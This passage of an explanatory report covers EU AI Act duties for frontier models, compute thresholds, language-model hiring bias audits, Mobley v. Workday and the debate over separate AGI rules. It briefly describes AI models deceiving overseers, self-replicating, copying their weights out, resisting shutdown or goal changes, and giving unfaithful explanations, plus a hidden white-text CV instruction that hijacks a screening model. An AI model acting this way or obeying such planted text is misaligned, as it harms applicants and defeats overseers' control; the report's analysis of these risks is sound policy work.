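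Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act defines systemic risk as large-scale risk to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights that comes from "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the text of Article 51 reposted by DATUREX, a model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one addition or multiplication).

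GPT-6 Astra has almost certainly passed that mark. OpenAI reportedly used 100,000 chips to train it. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, a plausible round number, together they would reach 10^25 operations in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| | Marta's lender and its credit tool | OpenAI and Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason the duties apply** | People use the output to decide on loans | The model is general-purpose and presumably among the most capable |
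| **Before release or use** | Manage risks, check the data, write documentation, assess the tool against the rules and register it | Notify the Commission within two weeks, write documentation, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), and assess and reduce systemic risks |
| **During use** | Monitor the tool, keep logs and have trained staff supervise it | Keep assessing the risks and protect the model against theft |
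| **If something goes seriously wrong** | Report it to a national authority | Report it to the Commission's AI Office |
| **What an affected person can demand** | Notice that the lender uses the tool, and an explanation of the decision | Nothing under Chapter V |
| **Largest fine for breaking these duties** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |

The lender has two roles because it built the tool and also uses it. If it had bought the tool, the seller would have most of the duties in the second row. Either way, the lender would also have to assess how the tool might affect applicants' fundamental rights before using it.

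The duties differ because they address different kinds of harm. A single bad decision can wrong Marta, so it helps her to have an explanation and a person with the power to reverse the decision. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, there is no particular applicant to notify, and an explanation afterwards would come too late. Chapter V therefore concentrates on what the developer does before release.

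### Loss of control without the term AGI

The Act as adopted in 2024 doesn't use the term "artificial general intelligence". Its preamble does list dangers that closely resemble those in the 2018 footnotes, including problems of control when a model isn't aligned with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The preamble also refers to the seven ethical requirements from the expert group's guidelines, but not to the argument about AGI.

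The duties in Chapter V are brief, and a Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it with input from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

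The safety chapter requires companies to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Code lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and the ability to create or improve AI models without human help. The last of these is the same worry the expert group had about self-improving AGI.

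In practice a company such as OpenAI has to work through several steps:

1. Before release, it sets risk tiers, levels of ability at which a model would become more dangerous, and describes the safeguards it would need at each.
2. It tests what the model can do, such as evading human oversight, and what it tends to do, such as pursuing goals it wasn't given. It also considers what the model will have access to, since a model that can run programs on the internet can do more damage than one that can only write text.
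3. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and goes ahead only if it is.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model and, in most cases, has outside evaluators test it too.

If the model later copied its own internal settings to a computer outside the company's control, the company would have five days to make a first report.

None of these steps requires deciding whether the model is an AGI. Metzinger and Floridi could both support testing whether a model hides its actions from its supervisors, even if they still disagreed about where AI is heading. The result would also help a regulator more than a verdict on AGI, because it would show which safeguard was missing.

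The third step is the weak point because each company sets its own level of acceptable risk, and its competitors may choose a different one. The AI Office can object, which makes the arrangement stricter than the White House accord, but it has no common limit against which to judge each company's reasoning.

### Which duties apply now

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) set the Act's general start date as 2 August 2026, and 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. Chapter V started on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone under it until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

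The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties because the technical standards that would tell companies how to meet them were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. The duties had been due to start six days later. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit, hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

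In October 2026 the Commission can fine a developer that fails to assess loss of control, but Marta's lender has another 14 months before the Act requires it to check its data for bias. A reader of the 2019 guidelines would have expected the reverse order, because the guidelines treated unfair decisions as a present problem and put AGI in a footnote. Chapter V covers a small number of large companies supervised by one regulator, while the high-risk rules cover thousands of lenders, employers and public offices in 27 countries. The GDPR also protects Marta in the meantime, and no older law of that kind covers frontier models. The delay therefore doesn't show that lawmakers now think loss of control is more urgent.

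### Is training compute a good stand-in for capability?

The amount of computation, or compute, used to train a language model is roughly

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers, and tokens are the chunks of text it learns from. The formula uses 6 because, for each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training software calculates how to correct it. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would need 6 × 10^24 and fall below it.

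A developer knows this number before training begins, which is a great advantage. Benchmarks can't be run until the model exists, and their scores vary with the harness and with practice. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold spares small companies and university researchers without a special exemption. Other things being equal, more compute produces more capable models.

Training methods often differ, and better ones can make up for less computing. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that uses about 37 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the formula took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported results close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, then one of the leading models.

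Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations three years later using 10^25 / 2^(36/8), or about 4.4 × 10^23, operations. Only the older model would be presumed to pose a systemic risk, even though the two would be equally capable.

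Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. For example, Astra's score on ARC Prize's Standard harness depended heavily on its reasoning-effort setting, but its training compute was the same at every setting. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers. The preamble to the Act partly deals with this by counting the computation used to generate artificial training data, though a regulator may find it hard to trace data that came from somebody else's model.

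Because the threshold creates only a presumption, these errors can be corrected. OpenAI could argue that a model above the line poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2024/1689/EU on artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the criteria for doing so are in Annex XIII and include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users. Compute is a poor measure of how capable or dangerous a particular model is, but a presumption based on it is a sensible way to decide which developers must report first.

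The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, and Article 51 gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let smaller training runs produce dangerous models, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because many more companies can then cross it with models that are no longer exceptional. When negotiators chose 10^25 in 2023, GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30.

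Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the rules are for. If they are meant for the most advanced models at any given time, as the definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, the threshold should rise as those models improve. But it should fall if the rules are meant to cover any model that could help someone make a weapon, because that ability doesn't become less dangerous when more companies have it.

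## A general-purpose model that screens job applicants

OpenAI can meet all its duties under Chapter V of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, while its customers use its model to reject job applicants. That use is high-risk, so the Act's rules for high-risk systems also apply, though mostly to different companies.

### From advert to rejection

Suppose a firm advertises for an accounts clerk and gets 300 applications. One is from Marta, whose CV has a four-month gap from her time in hospital. A short script turns each CV into plain text and sends it to a language model, along with the job advert and a prompt asking for a score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. The script then ranks the applicants by score. The office manager sees the top 20, and the other 280 get a rejection email. The model gives Marta a 71, three points short of the top 20, with the reason "limited recent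 experience".

| | Credit formula | Language model reading CVs |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Two numbers that an analyst chose | Everything in the CV, the advert and the prompt, including names and hobbies |
| **Repeatability** | The same numbers always give the same score | The score may change from one run to the next, or when the supplier updates the model |
| **Explanation** | The arithmetic shows how much each number contributed | The model writes a plausible reason, which may not be the real one |
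| **Testing** | The analyst can work out the result for every possible applicant | Testers can only try examples |
| **Correcting an error** | The lender changes a weight or adds a rule | The firm can rewrite the prompt, but usually only the supplier can retrain the model |

Unlike the credit formula's probability of default, Marta's score of 71 doesn't estimate anything in particular, because nobody fitted the model to records of which clerks did well. An applicant can also try to raise the score by hiding the instruction "give this candidate 100" in white text on a white page, and the model may follow it.

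The one-sentence reason is the least reliable part. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. The firm can get better evidence by deleting the gap from Marta's CV and having the model score it again several times. If her score rises to about 78 each time, the gap is probably the reason she didn't get an interview. The CJEU suggested a similar kind of explanation for credit scores.

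### What audits of hiring models found

Economists have long tested human recruiters by sending them matched CVs under different names. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones in Boston and Chicago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the method to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026.

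Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The model's instructions were to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, answered yes for applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black-sounding names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. In a similar test of gender on 13 of the models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the others favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap in either test.

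Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' later training caused it. But only one of their models dates from 2023, and that model may have been unusual. They also didn't test whether the training caused the reversal.

The averages also hide how often a name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest racial gap, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Black-sounding names won roughly 2,180 of these and White-sounding names 1,460, so most of the differences cancelled out. Even the steadiest of the newer models split 547 pairs. A candidate who loses an interview because of her name gains nothing when somebody else wins one because of his. (Some of the splits may come from details of particular names that have nothing to do with race.)

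An employer could easily miss effects of this size. A three-point gap breaches the four-fifths mark only if the favoured group's callback rate is below about 15%. The yes-or-no question may also understate the problem for the firm in the example, which accepts only 20 of 300 applicants, because a preference too slight to turn a yes into a no could still decide who comes 20th and who 21st.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the job advert instead, testing six models that anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1. When an advert used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as drive and competition, the models gave women lower recommendation scores. "Communal" language, which stresses qualities such as cooperation, partly reversed this. Coded wording that hinted at exclusion lowered the scores of non-White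 candidates.

The paper measures these effects with the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 when comparisons go either way equally often and 1 when they all go the same way. The effect of agentic language on women was 0.31, and the effect of coded wording on non-White candidates was large, between 0.65 and 0.76. But the main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's demographic group, which real CVs rarely have.

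The racial bias ran in the opposite direction to the one Gao and colleagues found in most newer models. Both results can be true, because the models, the clues to race and the questions all differed, but they make it hard to say that language models in general favour one group. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the design of an audit can matter about as much as demographic bias itself.

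An employer therefore can't rely on a published audit of the same model. The employer has to test the model with its own prompt and adverts, and again when the supplier updates it. If a manager rewrites an advert to sound more dynamic, that may change how the firm screens women, even if the software stays the same.

### When the employer becomes the provider

The AI Act places most of the high-risk duties on the company it calls the "provider". The firm in the example is the provider because it built its own tool, as Marta's lender did, even though it wrote only a short script and OpenAI did nearly all the technical work. From December 2027 it will need the same kinds of checks, logs and documentation as the lender.

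Article 25 covers companies that start with somebody else's finished system. Such a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

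The last of these would apply to a company that set up an ordinary office chatbot to sort job applications. The chatbot's original provider would no longer be responsible for that particular system, but it would have to give the company the information and technical access it needed, unless the provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses in advance.

It is less clear whether a firm takes on a manufacturer's duties when its recruiter pastes 300 CVs into a chatbot. The recruiter hasn't changed the software, but has arguably changed its purpose. If changing the purpose is enough, a firm with ten employees could take on those duties without noticing. Otherwise, the firm could avoid them by doing by hand what its competitor does with a script. No court has had to decide this yet because the duties haven't taken effect.

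Companies can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that does this takes over the duties of a *model* provider only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original training. An employer training a model on its old CVs would not come close to that threshold. So the firm can be the provider of the high-risk system while OpenAI remains the provider of the model inside it.

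Until December 2027, Marta's best protection is Article 22 of the GDPR. The law's preamble gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example of what the article covers, and nobody at the firm read her application before the script rejected it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case concerns purpose-built hiring tools, but its reasoning would also apply to language models. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its recruiting software and got none. Some rejections came outside business hours and some within an hour of his application, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

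Workday argued, much as SCHUFA had, that it only supplied a tool and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed him to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports her worry that companies could otherwise avoid liability by saying they had handed hiring over to AI. Mobley can therefore try to prove disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than another, whatever the motive.

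Workday also argued that its software can't reject anyone without the employer's involvement. Lin answered that Mobley's theory concerned the software's participation in the decision, which is broader than automatic rejection (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). One of the disputed tools grades how well an applicant's skills match a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". By this standard, the grade could count as participating in the decision even if recruiters often ignored it, whereas in the SCHUFA case the lender had to draw strongly on the score.

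The order let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 Lin also allowed a claim to proceed that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Marta's four months in hospital would be such a gap. Workday denies the claims and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

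On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to split up the group of 15,000 and to refuse to certify further classes that might include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silence whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature, which 112 employers had and nearly 500 hadn't. That argument isn't convincing without a comparison of rejection rates by age, and the data the two sides exchanged don't include applicants' ages. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anybody.

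Applicants may struggle even to prove that an employer used AI. Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026) say in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* that the employer in each of two other recent cases could win without the court deciding whether AI was used.

### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated decision system to dismiss or discipline a worker. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate its output with the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Employers may not use output that the reviewer can't corroborate.

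National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags a worker as chronically absent when she is on protected leave. A manager would break the law by just clicking "approve" without opening her file, which would show the mistake. The employer must also tell a worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and, if she asks, describe the data about her that the system used.

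The law would not help Marta, because it doesn't cover hiring. It will give workers in California a right to human corroboration when they lose a job because of software. An earlier bill did cover hiring, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, complaining that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on even the most innocuous tools, according to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025).

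### An agent that fills the vacancy

The firm's script processes every CV the same way. Suppose the firm replaces the script with an agent and tells the agent to fill the vacancy. The agent searches professional networks, writes to 200 people, answers their questions, interviews 40 of them by voice and sends the manager three names. Nobody prompts it between steps, and it may change its approach if few people reply.

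By the time the manager makes one decision, the agent has made hundreds, most of which don't look like decisions. It chose search terms, decided whom to write to first, and asked one candidate a harder question than another. Simpler software already does some of this. Fetch, one of the disputed Workday features, finds past applicants and suggests them to recruiters, and applicants it leaves out have no way of knowing.

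| Safeguard | What it depends on | Does it work with an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing before use** | A system that testers can run on invented candidates | Yes, but they must test whole searches and interviews |
| **Logs** | A record of each step | Yes, though an error may be hard to find among thousands of entries |
| **Comparing results between groups** | A count of everyone the system considered | Partly, because nobody knows whom the search missed |
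| **Human review** | A point at which a person can step in | Only if the agent has to stop and wait |
| **Notice, explanation and appeal** | A person who knows that she lost something | Not for people the agent never contacted |

Testing and logs apply to the whole system, so they still work when it makes many small decisions, but a right to an explanation applies to a particular decision. The AI Act includes both kinds of safeguard. It would probably treat the agent as high-risk whichever step eliminated a candidate, because its list of high-risk uses covers both filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The Act also bans software that infers emotions at work, and the Commission interprets the ban as covering job interviews.

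An employer that compares groups' pass rates only at each step can miss a large gap in the overall result. Suppose an agent filters people in four steps, and at each step the pass rate for older candidates is 90% of the rate for younger ones. Every step is above the four-fifths mark, but over all four steps, older candidates succeed only 66% as often (0.9^4), which is well below it.

Human review at the end is weak for a similar reason. The manager can reject any of the three finalists, but she can't rescue a good candidate whom the agent dropped on the first day. Asking her to approve every step would be worse, because she would probably approve everything after the first hundred. Having her review a random sample of the applications the agent dropped, with the reasons recorded at the time, would be more useful.

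SB 947 should work fairly well with agents, because a dismissal happens on a particular day to a particular person. It could still miss an agent that gave a worker fewer and worse shifts until she resigned. The definition that National Law Review quotes might also leave out some agents, since it covers systems that issue "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. An agent that talks to someone for an hour and then stops replying hasn't clearly issued simplified output, although a court could reasonably treat the silence as a classification.

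Article 25 has a related difficulty because applying it requires identifying who changed a system's intended purpose. That is easy if the firm tells the agent to fill a vacancy. But if the manager only tells the agent to deal with her inbox while she is on holiday, and the agent starts turning down applicants, nobody chose to use it for hiring. The article's wording fits that case badly, but I think the firm should still be responsible because it gave the agent access to the inbox and the power to reply.

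### Would it matter if the model were an AGI?

A more capable model might read Marta's CV better, treating her four months in hospital as largely irrelevant to her bookkeeping and asking her about the gap before scoring her. A model's ability therefore affects how often it makes mistakes, and greater ability also makes employers more willing to let it act alone.

But Marta loses the interview whether the software that wrongly rejects her is a skills-matching tool, GPT-3.5 or a system that meets every definition of AGI. In each case, she needs to know what happened, show that it was wrong and have somebody put it right. General intelligence would not guarantee fair treatment either, since human recruiters have it and can still be unfair. When the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies, applications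 with White-sounding names got more callbacks, by 1.6 percentage points according to Gao and colleagues.

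## Reasons for treating AGI separately, and the charge that it distracts

Marta needs the same remedies no matter how capable the software that rejects her is, so people who want separate rules for AGI have to justify them on other grounds. An early attempt is a chapter in *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a set of draft recommendations on AI ethics from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body with more than 400,000 members. Over 100 experts contributed to the draft.

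### The IEEE chapter that missed the final edition

The committee responsible for the chapter was worried about systems whose designers specify the goal wrongly or imprecisely. A weak system with the wrong goal does little damage. A very capable one might pursue that goal effectively, and might also gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any goal. The committee made these main recommendations:

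- Research teams should develop a "safety mindset" and look for unintended behaviour before it appears.
- Systems should be "safe by design". Restrictions and alarms are only a backup, so a system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators is unsafe even if a restriction stops it.
- Review boards of impartial experts should follow a project from the start and agree in advance what triggers a special review, such as a system that rapidly improves itself.
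- Researchers should share their safety work across companies and borders, even if they have reasons to keep other results secret.
- Developers should adopt Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity.

To support its case for starting early, the committee cited the programming language C, whose designers marked the end of each piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the front. This saved memory, but it means that a program that copies text without checking its length can overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and attackers still exploit this. The choice would have been easy to change in the early 1970s, before millions of programs depended on it.

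IEEE dealt with loans in a different chapter, on research methods, where it suggested that governments could withhold some licences or privileges from a bank that can't explain to customers how it decided on their applications.

The 2017 version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* kept the AGI chapter, according to an outline by Explore AI Ethics (2017). The 2019 version, which IEEE calls the first edition, has eleven chapters, none of them on AGI. IEEE wrote in the acknowledgements that it could not include the chapters on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality "for timing reasons", but might publish them later, once they had passed review.

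The omission is therefore poor evidence that IEEE had come to think AGI unrealistic. The dispute over AGI in the EU's expert group that same spring is also a weak explanation, because it would not account for the missing chapter on extended reality. Virginia Dignum, who had threatened to withdraw from the EU group, sat on IEEE's executive committee, but so did Richard Mallah, who co-chaired the AGI committee.

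### Five possible reasons for separate rules

The case for separate rules rests on five differences between AGI and automated decisions.

| | Automated decisions | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Present | Future |
| **Victims** | Identifiable people, such as Marta | Whole societies |
| **Main duties** | On the organisation using the system, during use | On the developer, before release |
| **Evidence** | Records of decisions and their outcomes | Forecasts and tests of what models can do |
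| **Correction** | Appeal or compensation | Possibly too late |

Timing is the weakest of these reasons. A future danger may still need attention now, as the example of C illustrates. This distinction in timing also disappears if AGI arrives, which Huang and Brockman say has already happened. Even if they are wrong, some of the dangers in the IEEE chapter don't require full AGI.

The difference between individual and social harm is also not always clear. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ended in 2019, spread people's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare office. This simple calculation made someone who had worked for six months and then claimed benefits for six appear to have cheated. The government used it to unlawfully claim about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

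Harm also spreads when many organisations use the same system. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 19% of reliable payers, and their mistakes are independent. Only about one reliable payer in 4,000 will be refused by all five, and the rest can borrow from at least one of them. If all five buy the same score and use the same cut-off, the same 19% can't borrow from any of them. A language model that thousands of employers use to read CVs could have a similar effect, so this reason for separate rules weakens as advanced models spread.

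Putting the main duties on developers makes sense when a model is dangerous whoever uses it, especially if anyone can download it, because nobody can recall the copies. But many harms depend on the user. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. As more organisations adopt a model, more of its harms will come from choices the developer never sees, like those of the firm that rejected Marta, so developers' duties are still necessary but no longer enough.

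Wide use also means that a mistake that happens once in a hundred tasks soon shows up in the records, and regulators can then learn more from those records than from a forecast. Records are less useful for judging the risk of rare disasters. If a model completes a million tasks without a disaster, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. At that upper limit, a billion tasks would lead to about 3,000 disasters. The calculation also assumes that later tasks resemble earlier ones, which is doubtful when people keep giving models more access. So regulators will still need tests and forecasts for the worst cases.

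The strongest reason for treating AGI separately is that correction may come too late, and wide use doesn't weaken that reason. OQ waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling, but a corrected score is still useful to her. A ruling five years after an engineered epidemic would be too late for the people who died. Some narrow systems also do irreversible harm. In 2021 researchers found that a program widely used in American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed it. The case for special rules is therefore strongest when harm is both irreversible and very widespread. Whether a system can cause such harm depends on what it can do and what it has access to, whether or not it is an AGI.

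### The charge of distraction

Many critics accept that advanced AI might be dangerous someday but think the subject already gets too much attention. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that putting hypothetical harms first takes money and lawmakers' attention away from existing ones.

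*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers from risks such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though the Lords did not rule out catastrophe. The article's own complaint is that wealthy people in the global North have decided which risk matters most. Misinformation campaigns had already done harm in Kenya before language models appeared.

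*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which in turn draw attention away from present harms. Both steps must hold for this version to be true. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the first step, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development then made people worry about extinction. It takes another version more seriously. Technology executives who resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves could well divert attention from present harms, but it isn't clear that talk of extinction gave them their influence.

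### Shared causes and shared remedies

The usual reply is that present and future harms have some of the same causes. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program's goal had been specified imprecisely, which is the fault that worried the IEEE committee.

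The remedies overlap less. Engineers could fix the hospital program by having it predict illness instead of cost, because the program did nothing to prevent the change. The IEEE committee also wanted research on systems that might resist correction, but repairing a hospital program doesn't require such research. Logs, outside testing and incident reports help with both problems, while appeals against loan refusals help only with automated decisions and protection against model theft helps only with AGI.

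Present harms may also make future ones more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI already in use could worsen other threats to humanity through its social and political effects. For example, if misinformation made people distrust their government, the government might struggle to organise a pandemic response. This argument gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about present harms, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely such effects are, so it doesn't show how much weight to give those harms.

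The 2016 White House report went further, claiming that near-term policies should be almost the same either way. The claim that some remedies are shared is weaker and easier to defend, but a government can't use it to decide how to divide a budget between the remedies that aren't shared.

### Near-term and long-term concerns

Researchers have often described this as a dispute between two camps. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had written of "two seemingly separate communities" and wanted to bridge the gap between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the labels cause some of the trouble, because "near-term" and "long-term" combine four questions whose answers can vary independently: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are.

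| Case | AI | Effects | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A lender wrongly refuses Marta** | Present | Immediate | High | One person |
| **Every lender uses the same biased score for 30 years** | Present | Over generations | Low | Millions |
| **An AGI gives one patient the wrong diagnosis** | Advanced | Immediate | Moderate | One person |
| **An AGI escapes human control** | Advanced | Permanent | Low | Everyone |

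Researchers who see the field as two camps are likely to neglect the second case. People worried about AGI may ignore it because it involves ordinary software, and it is too speculative for an audit of this year's loans. Prunkl and Whittlestone likewise ask whether unfair decisions by current systems could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality.

The labels can also lead people to argue about the wrong thing. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey showing that experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible today.

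Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the camps agree on particular policies without agreeing on the reasons for them. Legal scholars call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", and governments reached one when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such agreements suit disputes that can't be settled soon but involve urgent practical problems. Stix had seen this kind of dispute firsthand, since she was coordinating the European Commission's expert group while she wrote the paper.

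She and Matthijs Maas warn that policymakers may start to treat disagreeing experts as rival interest groups and discount them all. They contrast nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature, with two successes. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set common standards for genetic engineering, and a fairly united group of scientists helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. But three hand-picked cases can't show that unity caused the successes, and the United States left the missile treaty in 2002.

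### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AGI needs a separate approach. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, because organisations take decades to rearrange their work around a new technology. In an earlier study, they listed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them, such as estimating who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, much like the formula used to refuse Marta a loan.

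They would control advanced AI with the methods people already use for dangerous technology, such as audits, access limits and backup systems, and would make society more resilient to whatever goes wrong. They call catastrophe from misaligned AI the most speculative risk they discuss.

They also object to special measures against superintelligence. They argue that restricting who may build or obtain powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and make society depend on a few systems. If so, a measure meant to prevent a future catastrophe would worsen a present problem. This objection is more serious than the charge of distraction because it would hold even if attention were unlimited.

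Astra's rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument is mainly about how quickly people adopt AI, not how quickly it improves. A weakness in their argument is that slow adoption protects people only when somebody cautious decides whether to adopt. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but a criminal who wants help breaking into that hospital's computers needs nobody's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI too, which is true, but the hospital may be slow to adopt AI defenses as well.

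### What happens when people read about extinction

Most of the argument about distraction has relied on assertion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested one part of it in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific: 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

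The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about extinction and similar dangers, another's were about present harms, and the third's were about AI's benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

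If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should worry less about present harms than those who read nothing. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability to cause them** (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| **Likelihood** (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
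| **Impact** (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

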